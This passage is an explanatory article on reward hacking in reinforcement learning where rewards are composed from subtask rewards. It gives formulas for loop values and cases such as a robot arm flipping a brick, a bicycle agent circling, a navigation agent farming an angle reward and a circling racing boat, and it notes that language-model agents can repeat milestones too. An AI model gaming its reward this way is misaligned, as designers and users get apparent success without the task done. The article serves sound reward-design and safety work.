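# Reward hacking in long tasks whose rewards are built by hand from subtask rewards

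## Rewards, subtasks and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns to favour behaviour that earns higher rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns these rewards. For a long task, such as fetching a parcel and putting it on a shelf in another room, designers tend to give some reward for each subtask. The trained program sometimes collects these subtask rewards without completing the whole task.

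Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) write in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* that a long task can require the user "to manually compose rewards for individual subtasks", and that a poor composition can lead to reward hacking, "where the agent learns to optimize rewards without achieving the goal". They instead started from a logical description of the task.

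### States, actions and return

At each step the learning program, or agent, is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. For a robot arm, the state might hold the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and an action might set the speed of each motor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus the text so far, and its action as the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

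Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode with later rewards marked down. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the average return. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses one per cent of its value with each step of delay, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its face value. He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, trained a simulated arm at γ = 0.95, where the same distant reward would count for only 0.08. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends: a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Language-model training usually leaves γ at 1, since every response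 ends somewhere.

### The success measure and the written reward

The success measure is the designer's real criterion for the whole task. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots, each with an arm, to pick up a box and deliver it. They counted an attempt as a success if the box arrived within 0.5 metres of the goal, and as a failure if a robot fell or 45 seconds ran out.

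The simplest reward function, called a sparse reward, copies the success measure and gives 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. It fits the advice in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how. It is also hard to exploit if the check for success is sound, because the agent gets no reward unless the task succeeds.

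A reward given only for completing the whole task carries no information until the first success. All failed attempts have the same return, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so an attempt that nearly succeeded scores no better than one that made no progress. This problem is much worse in long tasks because, as Yang and colleagues note, the chance of stumbling on a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If random movement completes one subtask in every ten tries, an agent can learn that subtask, but random movement would complete five such subtasks in a row only once in 100,000 tries.

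Designers therefore turn to dense rewards, which are given at many steps along the way. According to *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dense rewards take a long time to build, suit only one task and break when the objects or surroundings change. Using a dense reward also means that the written reward and the success measure are two different functions. For example, *FOCUS* (2026), a work on robot learning from depth-camera images, lists seven terms in its reward for lifting a cube. Six of them, for reaching, grasping, lifting and the like, have weights between 5 and 16. The seventh is the success rate, which has almost no effect on training because its weight is 10⁻¹⁶, and is presumably included so that the software records it.

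Papers use "sparse" in different ways, which can mislead readers. The "sparse" lifting reward in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) gives 1 for touching a block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. Under the definition above, this is a composed reward, one that a person has assembled from subtask rewards.

### The parcel example

In an invented example, a robot has to pick up a parcel, carry it through a door and put it on a shelf. The success measure is whether the parcel ends up on the shelf. The designer gives a bonus of 1 for picking up the parcel, 1 for going through the door, and 10 for shelving the parcel, which ends the episode. The robot can earn the door bonus only once per episode, but there is no limit on the pick-up bonus. There is no time limit, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

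A robot that does the job properly picks up the parcel at step 10, passes the door at step 30 and shelves the parcel at step 50. Its return is

0.99¹⁰ × 1 + 0.99³⁰ × 1 + 0.99⁵⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.90 + 0.74 + 6.05 = 7.69

Nearly four fifths of this comes from the final reward, but the robot could still learn a shortcut instead if the shortcut earns more than 7.69.

### How designers put a reward together

Most composed rewards are weighted sums:

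R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + wₖrₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a the action, each r a subtask reward and each w its weight. For picking up and placing an object, He and colleagues used three terms, which rewarded bringing the gripper close, grasping stably and moving the object towards its goal. They set the weights by hand so that the terms had comparable sizes, and they reported success rates separately from reward. *IG-RFT* (2026) uses the same kind of sum at a higher level, adding a reward for finishing the whole task to a reward for subtasks. Yang and colleagues warn that every extra term gives the policy something new to exploit. How serious that is depends more on when each term gives reward than on the sum.

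A one-time bonus gives the agent a fixed reward b only the first time it completes a subtask in an episode. *ERA* (2025), a method for turning vision-language models into agents that act in an environment, gives such a bonus when, for example, the robot's hand first comes within a set distance of the object named in the instruction. The state has to record which bonuses the agent has already received, because otherwise two states that look identical could give different rewards. In the parcel example, the door bonus is one-time, but the agent receives the pick-up bonus at every completion, with no record of earlier ones.

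Other terms pay for time spent in a condition:

r(s) = b at every step while the condition holds, and 0 otherwise

The lifting term in *FOCUS* works this way, with a weight of 15 for as long as the cube is above a minimum height. The agent's total reward then depends on how long it keeps the cube there, so finishing the task quickly may earn it less.

With a payment for reduced distance, the agent earns by moving towards something:

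rₜ = c(dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

where d is the distance to the target and c a constant. An and colleagues have a close relative of this, 1 − e^(−2v), where v is the speed of the box towards the goal. It is zero when the box stands still and negative when the box moves away. A payment for being near is a different thing, although the two are easy to confuse. The approach term of He and colleagues is simply minus the distance between gripper and object, so it depends on where the gripper is at each step and not on whether it has just moved closer.

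Finally, stages can unlock in order, so that a later subtask pays only after the earlier ones. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021) divides the stacking of one object on another into five stages, from grasping to moving the gripper away. The total reward is that of the highest stage now active, plus a fixed amount for each stage below it:

R = rₖ + c(k − 1), where k is the highest active stage

This version determines the stage from the current state. An and colleagues instead use a counter that rises from stage 0 to stage 6 as the robot meets each condition, and can go back only around pick-up and release. After each episode, they also raise the weights of the rewards for the stage the robot reached and lower the rest, within fixed bounds. They wanted a fixed order because agents otherwise tend to find shortcuts, such as kicking the box to its destination. A kicked box might pass the 0.5-metre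 test, so the stages may enforce a requirement that the success measure leaves out.

### Reward hacking and learning traps

Reward hacking means getting high reward from the written reward function while doing badly on the success measure. In the case most accounts cite, the agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same items and never finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of such incidents, distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, in which an agent breaks a constraint that the developers thought was firm. When a reward is composed from subtask rewards, the environment may work as intended, and the flaw is in how those rewards add up.

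Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. A written reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_written(π) < J_written(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true value of 1, but the written reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms. Cleaning only the attic therefore gets a higher written reward than cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen (1 versus 0), even though its true value is lower (1 versus 2).

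Practically every composed reward is hackable under this definition, because Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every stochastic policy is allowed, two reward functions escape hackability only if one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability also doesn't show whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly. A designer needs to answer a narrower question, which is whether some behaviour that fails the task earns more under the written reward than the behaviour that completes it. In the parcel example, the question is whether the robot can collect more than 7.69 without shelving the parcel. The failing behaviour need not be the best one available under the written reward, and in some known cases of reward hacking it is not.

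An agent is in a learning trap if it fails at the task even though completing it would earn a higher return. For example, a parcel robot that picks up the parcel at step 10 and then stands still for ever has a return of 0.90. Shelving the parcel would bring it over eight times as much, but the robot has never got that far in training. A robot in a trap and a robot hacking its reward can look the same to an observer, because both are stuck on a subtask.

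Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool, produced both failures by changing a single reward. An agent on a grid of 25 cells earns 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away, loses 0.1 for each other step, and can end the episode early by falling into a pit four steps away. With γ = 0.95, the trip to the goal has a return of 6.38. Jueng first set the reward for the pit to +5. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs, although the pit was worth only about 4.0. Because the pit is close and ends the episode, the agent rarely discovered the goal. Jueng then set the reward to +20, and the agent again chose the pit in all ten runs, but now the pit was worth 16.86 and was the best choice. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng could tell the two cases apart because the grid was small enough to calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with the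 learned one. Jueng reports having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking.

Distance rewards create traps of this kind in larger problems. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a maze. The reward was 1 if the agent ended at the goal and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Ending at the goal earns the highest reward, but the path there leads away from the goal for a while. The agent learned to run into a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

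It is not always clear from published accounts which failure occurred. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) mentions a simulated arm that would not stack its Lego brick, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. In the published reward, holding the brick near the stack earns at most 0.5 per step and a finished stack earns 1. Over an episode of 150 steps, holding on could earn no more than 75 before discounting, while agents that stacked reliably had returns above 100. On those figures, the arm was in a trap rather than hacking its reward. This is a guess, because the failure turned up while the researchers were still designing the reward, perhaps with other values.

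Traps and reward hacking need different repairs. In a trap, the written reward already favours the right behaviour, so the designer can work on how the agent explores. Trott and colleagues ran attempts in pairs from the same start and penalised each attempt less the further it ended from the other's end point. That pushed the agent out of the corridor, and it found the goal in all five runs. A more thorough search doesn't help against reward hacking and may do harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared weaker and stronger agents on nine combinations of environment and faulty reward, mostly by varying the size of the model. Overall, the more capable agents overfitted the written reward and did worse on the true one, and in four of the nine combinations the true reward dropped abruptly past a threshold. A designer who mistakes a hack for a trap and responds with a bigger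 model or longer training may well make the agent better at the hack. Mistaking a trap for a hack is less serious, but the designer wastes effort rewriting a reward that already favoured the right behaviour.

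## Deciding whether to reward subtasks at all

Before choosing any weights, a designer has to decide whether to reward subtasks or only the finished task. The main argument for rewarding subtasks is the exploration problem, which is that random movement rarely completes several subtasks in a row.

Suppose a task has k subtasks, and an untrained agent completes each one with probability p once it has completed those before it. If only the full task is rewarded, an episode succeeds with probability pᵏ, so the agent needs about 1/pᵏ episodes to get its first reward. If each subtask has its own reward, the agent gets the first after about 1/p episodes and each later one about 1/p episodes after it has learned to do the earlier subtasks reliably, for a total of about k/p. With three subtasks and p = 0.01, that is 300 episodes instead of a million. Under either scheme, learning to earn a reward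 reliably takes many more episodes than getting it once.

Longer training helps little when only one episode in a million succeeds. Ten million steps, in episodes of 150 steps, make about 67,000 episodes, so the chance of seeing even one success is about 6%.

The argument for rewarding subtasks weakens quickly as the agent gets better. An agent that already completes each of five subtasks 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its episodes, so it often receives the sparse reward. Whether to reward subtasks therefore depends largely on what the agent can do before training starts.

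### What each choice has in its favour

Sutton and Barto's advice to specify what to achieve and not how is practical, because the agent may find a method that the designer would not have thought to reward. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to insert a drawer into a cabinet. The trained arm flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it in, without ever taking a stable grip on it. A bonus for grasping would have steered the arm away from this solution.

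An outcome reward also carries over from one task to the next. *π∗0.6* (2025), a method for improving a pretrained robot policy, uses the same rule for every task:

rₜ = 0 at the last step of a successful episode, −C at the last step of a failed one, and −1 at every other step

where C is a large constant. Without discounting, the return of a successful episode is minus the number of steps it took. The rule is not strictly sparse, since it charges for time, but it needs only a label for each episode and no list of subtasks.

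Popov and colleagues used subtask rewards but give three reasons for caution about them. Finding a good composed reward for a complex task takes considerable experimentation. The composed reward usually changes which behaviour is best, and a small mistake in it can stop the agent from learning the task. It may also require measurements that a real robot doesn't have, such as the exact position of an object.

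Subtask rewards can help with credit assignment as well as exploration. When the reward is sparse, it is hard to tell which actions in a long episode were good. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AtomicRL* that when a robot completes several subtasks and fails at the next, training penalizes the correct early actions along with the later mistake. If a robot completes each of four subtasks 80% of the time, 59% of its episodes fail, and in two thirds of those failures it did the first subtask correctly. Over many episodes, training still favors the correct actions because every success includes them, but the learning signal is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the task. *IG-RFT* attributes unstable training on real robots to sparse rewards for similar reasons.

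Even a carefully engineered reward can do worse than a learned one. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) compared a hand-made reward that used information available only in the simulator with rewards that a program learned from videos of the task. On four long manipulation tasks, the learned rewards led to an average success rate of 74.4%, about 25 percentage points higher than the hand-made reward did. The learned rewards were used with a separate policy for each subtask, which may account for part of the difference.

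### The brick-stacking study

In 2017, Popov and colleagues tested both choices on one task, using agents with no pretraining. A simulated arm with six joints and three fingers had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent received the joint angles and speeds and the positions of both bricks. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The researchers trained ten agents in each condition.

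They first trained the two halves of the task separately, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With the best training settings, the first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps for grasping and about 200,000 for stacking a brick already in the gripper. When they used the same kind of reward for the whole task, the agents made no progress, because random movement could complete either half alone but not both in sequence.

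For the whole task they then assembled rewards from these components:

| Component | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |
| Smooth reach | Rises as the fingers approach the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth approach to stack | Rises as the held brick approaches its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

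The arm receives these rewards at every step, since one-time rewards of this size could not add up to the returns of over 100 mentioned earlier.

The researchers compared four versions of the reward. They also repeated the comparison with some episodes starting with the brick already in the gripper.

| Version | Components | Every episode starts with both bricks on the table | Some episodes start with the brick in the gripper |
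|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stack | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp shaping | Grasp, stack | Agents learn to grasp, very slowly | Some agents solve the whole task |
| Reach and grasp shaping | Reach, grasp, stack | Agents learn to grasp much sooner, but not to stack | Better results |
| Full composite | All five | Agents solve the whole task | Agents solve it faster and more reliably |

With the full version, agents learned the task in under 10 million steps, which the researchers equate to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. They report that the trained policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. The two middle versions successfully rewarded grasping but left the same exploration problem at the next stage, because an arm holding a brick still had to find the stacked position by chance.

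### Three failures

Popov and colleagues also describe three failures they encountered while designing the reward. The diagnoses below are tentative because they assume the published reward values.

In one case, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Every grip that lifts the brick earns the same grasp reward, so the arm gets no extra reward for a usable grip until it has managed to stack. Under the published reward values, the arm was stuck in a local optimum, because only holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step, while a better grip followed by stacking would have earned 1.

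Another failure was the arm, mentioned earlier, that held on to its brick and so kept the grasping reward. Let h be the reward per step for holding the brick, s the reward per step once it is stacked, f the reward per step after a failed release, and p the chance that a release succeeds. Letting go is worthwhile when

ps + (1 − p)f > h, or p > (h − f)/(s − f)

With h = 0.5 and s = 1, an arm that gets no reward after a failed release should let go only when its chance of success is above 50%. If it can still get 0.125 per step by staying near the fallen brick, the threshold is 43%. Discounting doesn't change these thresholds, because it reduces all the rewards by the same factor.

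A delay between the two rewards raises the threshold. If n steps remain and the arm earns nothing for the first m steps after letting go, the chance of success must exceed 0.5n/(n − m), again assuming that a failed release earns nothing. With a delay of five steps, the threshold is 53% when 100 steps remain and 100% when 10 remain, so an arm that gets the brick into position with 10 or fewer steps left gains nothing by letting go.

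Early in training, the arm's chance of stacking successfully is presumably far below 50%, so letting go lowers its return. It learns to hold on and loses the practice that would have improved its chances. Yet the trained policies stacked a brick from the gripper in 98.2% of trials, well above the 50% threshold, which fits the earlier diagnosis of a trap. If stacking had instead earned a single reward of 1 and ended the episode, holding the brick for three more steps would have earned more than stacking it, and holding on would have been reward hacking.

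The same formula helps explain the results of the four versions. With reach and grasp shaping, holding the brick earns only 0.25, so letting go is worthwhile above a 25% chance of success, but the agents still didn't learn to stack. The full version doubles the maximum reward for holding, which raises the threshold to 50%. But it also rewards bringing the brick to the right place, where a release is much more likely to work, and this probably mattered more than the higher threshold.

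In the last failure, the arm flipped a brick over. A post by DeepMind (2020) gives the impression that the reward rose with the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna corrected this in the discussion of *Specification gaming*, the same post on another site, explaining that the arm received a fixed grasping reward whenever the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick put that face on top, so the arm collected the reward without grasping anything.

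Flipping the brick hacks the grasp term, since it earns as much as grasping and is easier. An agent trained on the composed reward can get stuck flipping even though stacking earns more (1 per step against 0.25, on the published values). The obvious fix is to measure the brick's height from a different point, which removes the reward for flipping. Rewarding only the outcome would not have helped if the same measurement had defined success. Krakovna notes that a sound definition of success would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the brick to be aligned with the one below.

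### Starting partway through the task

Instead of rewarding the early subtasks, designers can start some episodes with those subtasks already done. An agent that starts with the brick in its gripper needs to make only one discovery by chance to reach the final reward. In the brick-stacking study, adding only this starting point was not enough for the agent to learn from the sparse reward, probably because the agent still had to get from a brick on the table to a lifted brick with no reward along the way.

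Popov and colleagues then spread the starting points along the entire task. At the start of each episode, a controller that could already stack the bricks ran for a random number of steps, and the learning agent took over from there. Training episodes lasted 50 steps instead of 150. With the sparse reward alone, every agent learned a reliable policy within 1 million steps, about a tenth of what agents needed with the full composed reward and ordinary starts. Some episodes began so close to the end that the agent could easily succeed, and it could then learn the earlier parts by trying to reach states from which it already succeeded.

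The method requires a person or program that can already do at least part of the task. The 1 million steps don't include any work needed to obtain that controller. In a simulator, the designer can instead place the arm and objects directly in the chosen state. On a real robot, the demonstrator has to move them there in every episode.

More recent methods don't need demonstrations. Yin and colleagues used a program to generate four kinds of starting state, with the gripper away from the object, next to it, holding it in the air, or touching it when the object was close to its goal. They mixed all four from the beginning of training without imposing an order, and the agents learned the task backwards, first from states near the goal and later from the full range. In simulation, the policies reached success rates of 95% for inserting a peg, 94% for screwing in a table leg and 90% for the drawer.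 Three comparison methods each had 100 demonstrations but still struggled when the object could start anywhere in a wide area. They often learned to finish the task from near the goal, but not to do the whole task.

The designer has to supply a target object, a set of goal positions and a working area. The method also needs a program that can find workable grips and a simulator running a very large number of robots in parallel. Its reward still includes dense terms for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the goal, although Yin and colleagues kept these terms and their weights the same for every task.

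Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, takes starting states from the agent's own successes. Whenever the agent completes a subtask, the program saves the simulator's state. It also tracks how often the agent completes each subtask and looks for the biggest drop from one subtask to the next. If the agent completes four successive subtasks in 95%, 90%, 30% and 25% of episodes, the third is the bottleneck. About 30% of new episodes then start from saved states, mostly ones just before the bottleneck.

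When the task was to lift a cube and hold it at a target, this raised the average success rate over the middle half of 16 training runs from 36.3% to 99.0%. Fourteen of the runs ended with a success rate above 15%, compared with seven under ordinary training. The benefit was much less certain on a drawer-opening task. The same average rose from 70.7% to 80.0%, but a few runs did very badly, and the plain average hardly changed. Starting half of the episodes from saved states made results on that task significantly worse than ordinary training. Wong also warns that agents may learn a narrow solution from the saved states that they can't use in the full task.

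This method still requires the designer to list the subtasks and write a check for each one. A faulty check wastes training time by starting episodes in the wrong place, but it doesn't add any reward, so a flipped brick would earn nothing extra. The agent must complete a subtask at least once before there is a state to save, so the method may need help if even the first subtask is hard to find.

### Keeping subtask rewards out of the final objective

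*Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the brick-stacking researchers, uses subtask rewards differently. The researchers trained real robots to stack irregular blocks, giving each subtask its own policy, trained on its own reward. A scheduler chose which policies to run during an episode. The reaching and lifting policies brought the robot into situations where stacking was possible, and the stacking policy could learn from all the data.

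The policy for the whole task received a reward only when one block lay on the other and the gripper was at least 10 cm away, so it got nothing for holding on to the block. After two rounds of data collection totaling about 400,000 episodes, the final policy succeeded in 96% of trials. This method is more complicated than a weighted sum, and training still requires measurements for every subtask reward. Here a tracking system supplied those measurements, while the policies used camera images and the robot's own sensors.

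Changing the reward during training is a simpler option. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) trained agents first on the terms needed for the task, then added terms for side requirements such as smooth movement. When all terms were present from the start, some agents earned most of their reward from the side terms and never learned the task, which Freitag and colleagues call reward hacking. In many cases these agents were stuck with less reward than they could have earned, since agents trained in two stages earned more of the same full reward. The two-stage method made no difference on tasks that agents couldn't learn from the first set of terms.

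### Agents that can already do part of the task

Many robot projects now start from a vision-language-action model, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a policy can often complete the task in some attempts before reinforcement learning begins, which makes subtask rewards much less necessary for exploration.

Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards on ten long household-style tasks, starting from a policy that they had deliberately trained on few demonstrations. With a standard training algorithm, the success rate was 78.2% with a reward for final success only, 80.2% with added subtask rewards, and 81.8% with a dense progress reward. Each figure comes from about 500 test episodes, so differences of two or three points could be chance. Limiting how much a late failure reduced the credit for earlier subtasks had a much bigger effect,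 raising the success rate with the final-success reward from 78.2% to 87.8%. Dense rewards helped most early in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards later draw the policy towards local gains, so they reduced the weight of the dense reward as training went on.

Other results are more favourable to dense rewards. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), training with a success-or-failure reward did not converge reliably when the objects started in random positions, even from a strong pretrained policy. The proposed explanation is that this reward treats a barely successful attempt the same as an efficient one. A reward that took progress into account led to faster learning and higher final success on every task. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) reports gains of up to 5 percentage points over the previous best method, and *DenseReward* (2026) reports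 results competitive with or better than those of a sparse reward. Both used learned rewards, so they are weak evidence about rewards that a person assembles from subtasks. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, derived a dense reward from the sparse one and proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Their reward also sped up the training of pretrained robot policies.

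A pretrained model can also act as a teacher for a new agent. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) made standard tasks ten times longer and found that querying the teacher only occasionally still sped up learning considerably.

Language models show the same dependence on initial ability. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a graph-search problem that the starting model never solved. The model learned nothing under any of them, including two that estimate the value of intermediate steps by running the model onwards from them. If the model never reaches a correct answer, every such estimate is zero, so a dense reward derived from final outcomes adds no information to them. In a setting where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, it learned to solve the task under all four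 methods.

Before writing any reward, a designer can run the starting policy a few hundred times and count the successes. If 300 attempts produce none, the true success rate is probably below 1%. If some attempts succeed, it makes sense to try the outcome reward first and add subtask rewards only if learning stalls. If none succeed, starting attempts partway through the task is worth trying wherever a simulator or a demonstrator makes that possible. A designer who has neither will probably need subtask rewards, and then has to work out how an agent could collect them without finishing the task.

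## Finding subtask rewards that can be collected repeatedly

The simplest way to earn subtask rewards without finishing the task is to collect the same one repeatedly. The parcel robot can drop the parcel, pick it up again and collect another reward of 1, because it can earn the pick-up bonus any number of times. Loops like this are the best-documented failure of composed rewards. They are also among the easiest to find by calculation, because a short formula gives their value.

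### What a loop is worth

Suppose one pass round a loop takes L steps and pays a reward b at the end. Counting from the start of the loop, the rewards arrive after L steps, 2L steps, 3L steps and so on, so going round for ever is worth

V = bγᴸ + bγ²ᴸ + bγ³ᴸ + …

After one pass the agent is back where it began, with the same future ahead of it. That means V = γᴸ(b + V), and solving for V gives

V = bγᴸ/(1 − γᴸ)

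Say the parcel robot needs 10 steps to drop the parcel and pick it up again. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 0.9044/0.0956 ≈ 9.46. If the robot instead finishes the job from the moment of pick-up, it passes the door 20 steps later and shelves the parcel after 40, which is worth

0.99²⁰ × 1 + 0.99⁴⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.82 + 6.69 = 7.51

So a robot that maximises its return never delivers the parcel. The loop is also worth more from the start of the episode, at 9.46 compared with 7.69 for the full delivery.

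With no time limit, collecting a few extra bonuses and then delivering gives the robot a lower return than collecting bonuses forever. Delivering after n passes is worth (1 − γⁿᴸ) × 9.46 + γⁿᴸ × 7.51. This is a weighted average of the value of collecting bonuses forever (9.46) and the value of delivering right away (7.51), so it is less than 9.46 for any n.

To make delivery the better choice, the designer could raise the final reward F above about 12.9, so that 0.82 + 0.669F exceeds 9.46. This assumes that the robot always succeeds. If only 70% of its deliveries work, and the robot earns nothing after a failure, F has to exceed about 18.5.

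The required reward also depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | Value of the loop | Value of finishing, with a final reward of 10 | Final reward needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 28.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 8.8 |
| 0.97 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 7.51 | 12.9 |
| 0.999 | 99.45 | 10.59 | 102.5 |

From about γ = 0.97 upwards, the further ahead the agent looks, the larger the final reward must be to make finishing better than looping. When γ is close to 1, the loop is worth roughly its average reward per step, b/L, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the loop about ten times as valuable. The value of finishing barely changes, because it can't exceed the 11 points available. A designer who raises γ to help the agent plan a long task may therefore make a previously harmless loop more valuable than finishing.

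Lowering γ helps only up to a point. At γ = 0.90, a reward 40 steps away is discounted to 1.5% of its original value, so the agent prefers the nearby bonus unless the final reward is very large.

Language-model agents can also repeat milestones, and γ is usually set to 1 for them. Without discounting, no final reward is large enough to outweigh the repeated bonuses unless something limits how many times the agent can collect them. A time limit does that, but it brings back the mixed strategy. Delaying delivery doesn't reduce its reward, so the robot does best by collecting pick-up bonuses until 40 steps remain and then delivering the parcel. It would still pass a test that checked only whether the parcel reached the shelf.

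### Loops in which the agent undoes its own progress

The parcel robot can collect its bonus repeatedly because there is no penalty for dropping the parcel. An early real case had the same flaw. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, their hand-built reward function rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

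On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, a bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a goal outside the circle and then 40 metres further away again. This reward is given for the first half of the lap, with no penalty for the second, so the agent can collect it on every lap. The distance reward c(dₜ − dₜ₊₁) would have avoided the problem, because it turns negative when the agent retreats. The speed term 1 − e^(−2v), which An and colleagues used for their box-carrying robots, also avoids it. This term is never more than 2v, so, ignoring discounting, a robot can't gain net reward from it by carrying the box towards the goal and back again.

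Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, moving from the last position to the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. If a designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a forward move along the row earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Riding straight from the far end to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, so riding back and forth earns more after 107 round trips.

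Klassen's repair subtracts 3 for every move back. A round trip then loses 2, which is just the penalty for the time it takes. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known faults in added rewards to those that lack this form, and proved a theorem about those that have it. Randløv and Alstrøm did later solve the combined problem of balancing and riding to the goal.

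A more recent case shows how such a loop can escape notice. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained agents to find places in simulated buildings. The agent receives a photograph, has to work out where the camera stood, and must go there and stop. It can move forwards 25 centimetres, turn 30° or stop, and it has at most 1,000 steps. The reward, which other researchers had composed for the same task, included:

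- 5 for stopping within 1 metre of the goal, and another 5 for facing the right way on stopping, to within 25°
- the reduction in distance to the goal since the last step
- the reduction in the angle between the agent's view and the goal, in radians, but only within 1 metre of the goal
- a charge of 0.01 per step

The fault is in the third term. The agent entered the 1-metre circle facing away from the goal, turned towards it and collected the angle reward. It then left the circle, turned away from the goal outside, where this was not penalised, and went back in to collect the reward again. It kept repeating this and never ended the episode.

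A rough calculation shows why this earned more reward than stopping correctly. A half turn is π radians, so one pass can earn up to 3.14 from the angle term. The distance rewards cancel out over the pass. If a pass takes 20 steps, the time penalty is only 0.2, which leaves 2.94. Four such passes earn more than the 10 points for stopping correctly, and 1,000 steps leave room for 50 passes.

The hack appeared after about 300 million training steps. The training reward rose dramatically, while the success rate and the efficiency of the agent's routes dropped. Yadav and colleagues repaired the term by defining the angle as π everywhere outside the circle and paying for changes in that number:

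angle reward = θ̂ₜ₋₁ − θ̂ₜ, where θ̂ is the actual angle inside the circle and π outside it

The agent now receives a reward of π minus its current angle when it enters the circle. When it leaves, it loses all the reward it has received from the term since entering, so a full pass gives no net reward.

The success rate was 82.0% with the repaired reward and 76.5% with the old one. Both figures come from each agent's best evaluation during training. The agent with the old reward got much worse after it found the loop, so these figures probably understate the damage.

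With a weaker agent, which had a smaller visual network and no pretraining, the repair barely changed the success rate (60.6% before, 59.9% after), although the routes became more efficient. A researcher who tested only that agent and measured only success would have had no reason to suspect the reward. Yadav and colleagues think earlier work missed the flaw because it appears only when training is large enough. This fits the finding in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents tend to do worse under a faulty reward.

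### Loops in which the environment restores the reward

Sometimes the agent can collect a reward again without undoing anything, because the environment replaces what the agent has used up. The standard example is the circling boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes first-hand. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's own score as the training reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

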